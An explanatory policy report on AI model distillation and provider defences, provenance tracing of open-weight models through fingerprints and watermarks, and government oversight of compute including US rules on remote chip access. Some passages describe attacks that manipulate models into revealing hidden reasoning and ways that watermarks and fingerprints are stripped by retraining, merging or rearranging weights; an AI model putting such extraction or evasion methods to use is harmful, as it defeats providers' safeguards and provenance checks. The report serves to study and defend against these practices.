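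The benchmark scores show that full reasoning is more useful to a distiller than summaries, but not what share of the benefit is lost when only summaries are available. That share depends on the student model's score before training. Summaries still provided more than half of the improvement that full reasoning did if the student started at 60%, but less than a fifth if it started at 70%. The scores themselves are also less meaningful because of flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. Comparing two students on the same problems is still useful.

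The false-positive rate covers only mistakes about innocent requests. As with other misuse classifiers, Anthropic can't easily measure how many attempts this one misses.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that it had added several defences. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports tests with six attacking models. The attacks' success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for extracting reasoning from earlier requests, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning about the current request.

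OpenAI's tests measure how well its models resist the attacks its testers tried, while Anthropic's estimate comes from real traffic, where distillers can change their methods. Neither measures how much ability has reached rival models. In 2026, OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. The bans show active enforcement but also suggest that distillers can still get new accounts.

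### What the defences cost

The false-positive rate is just under 0.1%, so a legitimate company whose software sends Claude 10,000 requests a day could lose up to ten of them and pay for each one. This assumes that errors fall evenly on all customers. A company that often asks Claude to explain its earlier steps might lose many more, because its requests look more like a distiller's. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that edited past conversations.

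Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to supervise their agents. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If a customer can't read it, the agent may continue unnoticed for longer, perhaps until it deletes something. The provider can still read the reasoning, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent was meant to do. A summary may be enough for routine work, but companies that let agents take costly or irreversible actions have a stronger claim to the full text.

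The American agencies also advised companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that they are less useful as training data. A distiller might then train on flawed answers without realising it, but a hospital or bank that the provider wrongly suspected might also receive them. This could be worse for customers than a refusal, because they can complain about a refusal or try another model, but may unknowingly rely on a slightly worse answer.

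Anthropic also loses revenue when it blocks distillers, because they are paying customers. It said it had given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. Anthropic acknowledged that incentives in the industry often favour doing nothing. A company that ignores distillation collects the fees now, while the harm from a stronger competitor comes later and falls partly on other companies.

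### How much distillation matters

American officials and outside experts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but called distillation "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before adopting new restrictions.

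The number of exchanges isn't enough to show how much distillation improved the Chinese developers' models. A modest number of good examples can improve a model a lot, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have mattered even though they were only about 1% of the total that Anthropic reported. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 described improving several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have been very valuable. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which the Chinese developers could do but their American competitors can't.

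It seems safer to conclude from this evidence that distillation was one of several reasons for China's progress. A developer still needs skilled staff, chips and other data to turn another model's answers into a competitive product. Distillation may have been the main reason for the progress of particular models, but nobody has published a comparison that shows this.

The safety argument against distillation applies regardless of who is ahead. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without those protections, especially if a developer publishes the weights. A distiller can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but the answers it collected from the original won't be enough on their own.

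In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but objects to the use of fake accounts and the copying of its models without permission. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and the law is not yet clear on this.

Distillation is not in itself illegal. A provider can accuse a distiller of breaching its terms, but would have to enforce them against a foreign company that used other people's accounts. A copyright claim is doubtful because American law requires a human author and a model wrote the answers. Trade secret law may protect hidden reasoning better than answers the provider sells to anyone. The resellers may be easier to pursue than the distillers. Feldman calls the resellers' business illegal and argues that the US government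 already has the tools to act against it.

The American companies have also been accused of hypocrisy. *爬別人的資料叫「合理使用」，自家模型被抄卻喊侵權？* (TechNews, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider article, describes criticism that AI companies call it "fair use" when they take other people's work from the web but complain when rivals copy their models. Anthropic still defends its acquisition and use of training data as fair use in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld.

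The companies can answer that distillers opened fraudulent accounts, whereas crawlers usually copy pages that anyone can read. This difference supports their complaint about fraud more than their complaint about copying. Some crawlers have also ignored website owners' rules against copying. A novelist whose book was used to train Claude without her permission may struggle to see why Claude's answers deserve better protection than her book.

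### When one company tightens its controls

A distiller can use any model that is better than its own at some task, and several companies sell one. If Anthropic makes extraction from Claude ten times as expensive and a competitor's model is nearly as good, the distiller can switch to that model. Anthropic warned that attackers would turn to models with weaker defences unless other companies acted too. The American agencies reported that distillers already spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes.

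Other companies have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July 2026. Its operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI had hidden. They did not break into OpenAI's systems or its customers' stored conversations. CNAS notes that Google has documented similar activity without naming those responsible.

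Companies that share indicators of misuse can detect campaigns that would look small to each of them alone. Suppose a distiller uses hundreds of accounts to send 25,000 similar prompts to each of four providers. Each provider might mistake the prompts for a busy customer's traffic. If one provider identifies the campaign and passes on its internet addresses, payment details or a description of its prompts, the other three can search for the same indicators. They don't need to exchange customers' conversations. Anthropic shares such indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares them within the industry.

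The agencies want cloud companies and services that offer many models through one interface to join in. That would help where the developer doesn't hold the logs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, another American think tank, argues that the industry's defences are necessary but insufficient, and that the government should intervene.

Shared signals go out of date when a distiller changes its addresses or cards. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a start-up and three others trust the report, the start-up could lose access to all four providers without learning why. Companies could reduce this risk by investigating a reported account themselves before acting against its owner.

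None of this covers open-weight models, which people can run without an account. The advisory lists one of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

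## What can be traced after weights and outputs leave the provider?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot check who uses it or ban them. Investigators can still look for signs of the model in the altered copies that people publish and in the text, pictures and sound it produces. They can often identify the model from these signs, but rarely the person who used it.

### After the download

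Someone who downloads a model gets a copy that runs without sending anything back to the developer. The developer can't delete that copy or, if it finds a flaw, make the user switch to a corrected version. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw weights it has already released. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models. Retraining can remove the safeguards inside the weights, and one skilled team can publish the altered model for others to download.

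According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models also acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor misuse after an open release. The code encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model.

Hosting sites still count a model's downloads, but the count measures requests for a file, not people or uses. A company's servers may fetch the same model each time they restart, and a whole university may share one copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded was an explicit-image detector, perhaps because automated moderation systems use it.

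Developers can also study the altered versions that people publish, and watch for misuse of similar models hosted by companies. If fraudsters use a hosted chatbot to write fake invoices, some people are probably using an equally capable open-weight model the same way. Tse and colleagues recommend both methods but accept that developers still won't see most use. Misuse of hosted models may also differ from misuse of open-weight models, because people who want to avoid a provider's logs have a reason to choose open weights.

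A developer can keep its ability to monitor use for a while by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Security partners vetted by Z.AI tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Family trees and lost licences

On Hugging Face, people who upload a model can name the one it came from. Laufer and colleagues used this information to draw family trees of models. One IBM model had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations, although only two of its 18 direct offspring had any descendants of their own. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads go to models that people have modified in two or more rounds.

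Uploaders to Hugging Face can choose whether to name a model's parent, the model it was derived from, and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. If that share still held in July 2026, when the site had 2.9 million repositories, about 1.7 million of them had no documented parent. Some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent, but the missing entry isn't enough to identify them.

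The developer's rules on use are often missing too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a licence for 85% but an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2%. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, and Chae and colleagues think the rights it grants are too broad to leave room for separate limits on use.

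Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into finished software. They collected data on 1.6 million models and found 136,375 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used one of the more popular ones. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Licences written for AI models, which may forbid military use, for example, were kept in 0.4% of cases, and bans on commercial use were kept in 6.7%.

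A project that loses a model's licence isn't always in breach. If it only tells the user's computer to fetch the model from Hugging Face, it may not need to pass on the licence, because it doesn't distribute the model itself. Carelessness probably explains many of the real conflicts, since the team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of them. But a company that builds on a project that has lost the licence may never learn that the model's developer prohibited its intended use.

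### Recognising a copied model

If nobody has named a model's parent, an examiner can compare its weights with those of a suspected parent, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads weights from the same positions in two models and calculates their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the two sets of weights follow the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares features that survive heavier training, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. It takes about two minutes and doesn't require downloading the whole model.

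Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models with documented parents and 107 unrelated pairs. It identified all 13 parents and produced no false matches. But the test was small, and a tool with a false-positive rate of almost 3% would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 107 pairs. In a test of 65 models in *SELF* (2025), three methods detected 63%, 89% and 98% of the related models at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper proposed the method that detected 98%. All three missed a model that contained only a small share of another model.

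A wrong or unclear tracing result can damage a company's reputation. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The score looks suspicious by the group's own ranges, in which unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 and related ones above 0.9. The group's code then went offline, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

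People can disguise a copied model by rearranging its weights in ways that don't change its answers. Comparing weights also can't reveal distillation, because a distilled model shares no weights with its teacher. For example, examining Moonshot's weights couldn't confirm that it trained on Claude's answers. Comparison also requires access to the weights, so if a company runs a copied model behind its own API, outsiders can only ask it questions.

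Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can prepare to trace the model by training it to give odd answers to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two of these fingerprints. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to answer each of eight strings of random characters with the same secret string. The other method uses 1,024 ordinary-looking questions with unexpected answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. To test a suspect service, the developer asks it the questions and counts the secret answers.

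Planted fingerprints don't reliably survive changes to the model. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both found that further training completely erased a hash-based fingerprint, but they report different results for Instructional Fingerprinting. In *DNF*, it still worked every time after further training and held up well when the team merged the model with another (combined their weights). In *KinGuard*, it was unreliable after further training and soon disappeared in merging. The teams used different models and training data, and each was proposing its own fingerprint, so a developer would have to run its own tests.

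Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to test whether a suspect model derives from a developer's model without planting anything. A model predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on. If the developer shuffled its training texts at random and recorded the order, it can check whether the suspect model also predicts the later ones better. An independent model could match that order only by luck, so the developer can calculate the chance of a coincidence exactly, as a publisher can with canaries. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, this chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

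The same idea works on text alone, such as the posts of a suspicious social media account, but it takes more effort. With several hundred thousand tokens, the developer can look for phrases that overlap with its training texts. With only a few hundred, it has to repeat the last part of training several times with the training texts in different orders.

### A watermark in the words

A provider can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as the model writes. In a method John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary "green". It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. The green list keeps changing, so readers don't notice a pattern. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

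Suppose a share *g* of the vocabulary is green, and a text has *T* words, of which *k* are green. (Real systems count tokens instead of words.) A writer who doesn't know the key will use about *gT* green words by chance. The test measures how far *k* is above that number, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*k* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

For a text of 200 words with *g* = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 90, *z* is about 6.5, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. If someone rewrites the text and only 60 green words remain, *z* falls to about 1.6. Roughly one unmarked text in 20 would score that high, so a teacher couldn't fairly accuse a student on this evidence.

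Longer texts are easier to test. If the same 30% of words are green in a rewritten report of 2,000 words, *z* is about 5.2. A rewrite that hides the watermark in a short essay may therefore fail to hide it in a long report. The watermark is weakest where the model has little choice of words, as in a sum or a line of code, because favouring green words there would make the answer wrong.

A provider can add this watermark to all the text its hosted model generates, but someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that selects the words and can leave the watermark out.

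### Watermarks inside open weights

To get around this, developers can build the preference for certain words into the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this by changing the model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for each possible next word. The paper compares this method with three earlier ones on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of marked texts that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

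| Watermark | News text | News text after another model paraphrased it | News text after further training | Answers to instructions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW Distilled | 99 | 60 | 95 | 9 |
| GaussMark | 85 | 55 | 78 | 30 |
| Unremovable | 99 | 72 | 97 | 71 |
| OpenStamp | 100 | 91 | 100 | 70 |

The further training used a common set of instructions and answers, the kind used to turn a raw model into a chatbot. The last column is therefore probably the best guide to everyday use, since people mostly ask chatbots questions rather than have them continue news articles. Storing the weights less precisely made little difference.

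Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found larger losses from further training. After they fine-tuned a watermarked model on mathematics or German, detection in that subject fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. In other subjects, it fell to between 28% and 40%. Merging a watermarked model equally with an unmarked one also reduced detection, from about 89% to 34% for GaussMark, one of the methods tested.

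More than 40,000 merged models are public on Hugging Face, and most of their makers probably weren't trying to remove a watermark. Scharff and colleagues therefore simulated merging while training the watermark into the model, which raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method. This should help when merging removes a watermark by accident, but someone who wants to remove it can keep training the model until the watermark fades.

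Checking for the OpenStamp watermark also depends on the developer, which keeps a private, unmarked version of the final layer and measures how much more probable a text is under the marked model than under the unmarked one. A court or university would have to send texts to the developer and trust its answer. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives no exact false-positive rate, because unmarked texts from different sources typically score differently. The method also cannot protect models whose original weights are already public.

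### Pictures, sound and video

A picture or sound file can contain a signed record of its origin. Companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft back C2PA, the main standard for these records. The software that makes a picture records what it did, calculates a short code (a hash) from the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. A screenshot of the picture does not carry over the original's record.

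Websites can lose the provenance record too. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*).

Companies can also hide a watermark in the pixels or sound waves, where it is more likely to survive a screenshot or compression. Google does this with SynthID. If a file has neither kind of mark, a detector can look for statistical patterns typical of AI output.

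| Method | How it can fail | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Someone takes a screenshot, or a website deletes the record | The signer's software made or edited this file, and nobody has changed it since |
| Hidden watermark | Heavy editing or deliberate removal | A particular company's tool probably made it |
| Detector without a mark | New AI models or unusual human work | The file resembles known AI output |

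A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is true, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge watermarks and other signs of origin with fairly simple methods, so a positive result also needs some caution.

Detectors already sort large amounts of music. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone used bots to collect royalties. These figures exclude any AI tracks that Deezer's detector missed.

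Screening music is easier than looking for dangerous conversations because AI tracks are common. Suppose 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human-made tracks arrive in a day, and a detector catches 95% of the AI tracks but wrongly flags 1% of the human-made ones. About 99% of its flags will be correct, but it will still mislabel 900 tracks by human musicians, who need a way to appeal. Researchers accept similar errors when they estimate how much AI text official documents contain, because they are measuring a total rather than accusing individual writers.

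A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. If half the pictures on a site are AI-generated and 60% of those have a mark, an unmarked picture still has a 29% chance of being AI-generated. The chance is higher for a picture meant to deceive, because forgers can choose a tool that adds no mark. Most real photographs have no signed record either, so a newspaper that distrusted every unsigned picture would have to reject nearly all its archive.

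### Who must label, and who must check

The EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act require some labels on AI-generated content. California delayed its first requirements until August 2026 and added others for platforms and camera makers.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video | Mark outputs so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
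| EU: deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California: providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California: large online platforms | Look for standard provenance data and show users what it says | 1 January 2027 |
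| California: sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer users the option of a hidden disclosure | 1 January 2028 |

The EU rule for providers covers text, while California's does not. Both have exceptions. In the EU, for example, a publisher doesn't have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU, and $5,000 per violation per day in California.

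California is more specific than the EU about who must look for labels. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make their marks detectable by software, but it doesn't require social networks in general to search for them. The EU's separate rules for very large platforms list labelling deepfakes as one of several measures a platform may take to reduce risks.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law solves the problem of open weights. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the labelling duties, so a company that offers an open image generator in the EU must ensure that it marks its pictures, but users can remove the mark. In California, a provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the licensee still has a copy of the model.

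### Identifying agents

An AI agent that books a hotel leaves records with the hotel and the bank, but they may not know whose agent it was, or even that it was an agent. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described proposals to give agents digital identities that others can verify, separate identifiers for each running copy, and explicit permissions from their users, but considered these systems too new to judge.

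Some products already use digital signatures to help trace what AI agents do. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site that checks the signature can distinguish the agent from a program impersonating it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. If the agent orders ten televisions instead of one, the shop and the bank can use these statements to check who made the mistake.

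A signature can also protect a log of the agent's actions. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the agent's operator signs the latest entry and gives a copy of the signature to an outsider. If the operator later deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Ordinary company logs, such as Uber's records of its staff's agents, don't necessarily give outsiders this assurance. But outsiders can't use a signed log to detect an action that the operator never recorded.

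These systems work best for operators who want others to recognise their agents. A criminal who runs an agent on an open-weight model has no reason to identify it. A shop that refused all unsigned visitors would turn away nearly everyone who uses an ordinary browser. An identifier can also point to the wrong person if a criminal has stolen it, as happens with AI keys.

### What hosting sites and platforms can still do

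Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring once a developer has published a model's weights. A hosting site can require people to sign in before they download a risky model. It can also remove a model and compare new uploads with the removed model's fingerprint, in case someone reposts it under another name.

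Models removed from one site often reappear on another. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). A ban still makes models harder to find for people who don't know where else to look.

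Platforms that distribute outputs can sometimes act without knowing where a file came from. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required them to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated. The victim doesn't have to prove which model made the image, and the platform can remove it even if it has no watermark.

The size of the best open-weight models also limits who can use them privately. Tse and colleagues note that running or fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. People who can't afford to buy the machines have to rent them or use a hosted copy.

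## What can governments see of the computing power behind AI?

Governments can find the machines that run AI more easily than they can find its data or its users. In a large data centre, 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The electricity company has to know about a load that large, and a satellite can photograph the building. Advanced chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A government with influence over these companies can learn how many chips leave the factory and stop some buyers from getting them.

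A count of chips doesn't show who is renting them or what for. The companies that run the data centres know more about that, so most plans for monitoring compute depend on them.

### Customer checks for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. The government would set the threshold, adjust it as the technology changed, and specify which records the companies must keep and which high-risk customers they must report. A start-up that wanted 10,000 chips for three months would have to prove its identity, but not one that rented eight. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt the scheme, since a customer refused in one country could otherwise rent in another.

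*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what AI developers report, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off a customer. Record-keeping is the easiest, because the companies already collect much of the information for billing. They could also check the training figures that European regulators now take on trust. Enforcement needs a clear legal order, or cloud companies would decide for themselves who may develop AI.

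In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was still not final when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the order requiring the training reports.

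Since then, the US government has required customer checks through export rules instead. In January 2026, it began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. As one condition of sale, the company receiving the chips must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that buys these chips must therefore screen its customers on behalf of the US government, which has few ways to find out how well it does so.

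### What a cloud company can infer

A cloud company can learn something about a customer's work without reading any of it. It has to interpret patterns such as these:

| What the cloud company observes | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of connected chips near full power for weeks | Training a large model | A climate or physics simulation |
| Regular bursts of traffic among all the chips | Training, because the chips combine their results after each step | Other scientific work split across many chips |
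| Very large files saved at steady intervals | Training, because developers save copies of the weights in case of a fault | Routine backups |
| Power that follows the working day, with many small messages to and from the internet | People using a finished model | Another busy online service |

The company can also estimate how much computing a training run took. If a customer uses *n* chips for *t* seconds, each chip can do at most *p* operations a second, and the customer achieves a share *u* of that maximum, the total is *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*. The bill shows the number of chips and the hours. Power readings help to narrow down *u*, but not to a single figure. For example, 10,000 H200 chips running for 60 days, each capable of about 990 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 20% of the maximum and about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50%.

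Training and heavy use are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on how well those attempts did. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which looks the same from outside as answering customers' questions. Running one model to produce training data for another would also look like serving many customers.

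The patterns also do not distinguish lawful from unlawful work. A drug company and a weapons programme could rent the same chips for the same length of time and produce identical power readings. To find out more, the cloud company would have to ask the customer or inspect the work, but customers increasingly encrypt data even while the chips are processing it.

The patterns can also expose business secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips and develop AI models. If one of them tracked its customers' workloads closely, it could learn that a competitor had started a large training run months before the competitor announced anything.

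### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could often legally rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies the controls were meant to stop.

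A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

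The condition still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the data centre needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 are enough.

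A group of 760 chips is a small share of a modern data centre, but it is enough to train a serious model slowly. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with about the same computing speed as the H200. At that rate, 760 chips would need five months. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and work as one, so a customer with 700 chips at each of three unconnected sites might stay below it.

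A data centre has to find out who owns its customers, directly and indirectly. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H200s. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, so the data centre needs a licence. But real ownership can be much harder to trace. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of companies. A data centre's sales staff are unlikely to do that much research on each customer.

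The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, so the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 chips to recommend shoes could use some of them to train a language model, and the data centre would have only the retailer's word and some ambiguous patterns as evidence of how the chips were used.

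Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. A Malaysian bank that wants its own chips must wait for a licence, but an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Malaysia without one and rent them to the bank.

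The United States has also given up, for now, on controlling exports of the models themselves. The government never enforced a January 2025 rule that would have restricted exports of some model weights, and the new rule formally cancels it.

### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers reacted before anyone had been caught breaking the new rule. Nvidia had reportedly already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the chip-supply research company SemiAnalysis collects reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related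 projects. The article estimates that $11 billion or more is at stake in 2026, and honest customers bear part of that cost.

Enforcing the rule will be harder than frightening suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long relied on one export control officer to cover South-East Asia and Australia, where data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

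Political will may matter as much as staff. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies and organisations on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the case became a public scandal. It could probably see enough to act much earlier.

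The rule also has legal weak points. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will count linked sites together. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Much of the checking may therefore fall to governments such as Malaysia's, which has required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025.

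Chinese developers seem to expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot thinks its major releases would come half as often, a year or more apart, if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement would leave the United States with 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of six times, which means Chinese companies would have about half as much compute as they otherwise would. But Rhodium's scenario also assumes that the government stops smuggling and withdraws the licences to sell H200s to China, so the new rule alone would achieve only part of this reduction. Rhodium thinks a muddled compromise between strict controls and deals with China is more likely.

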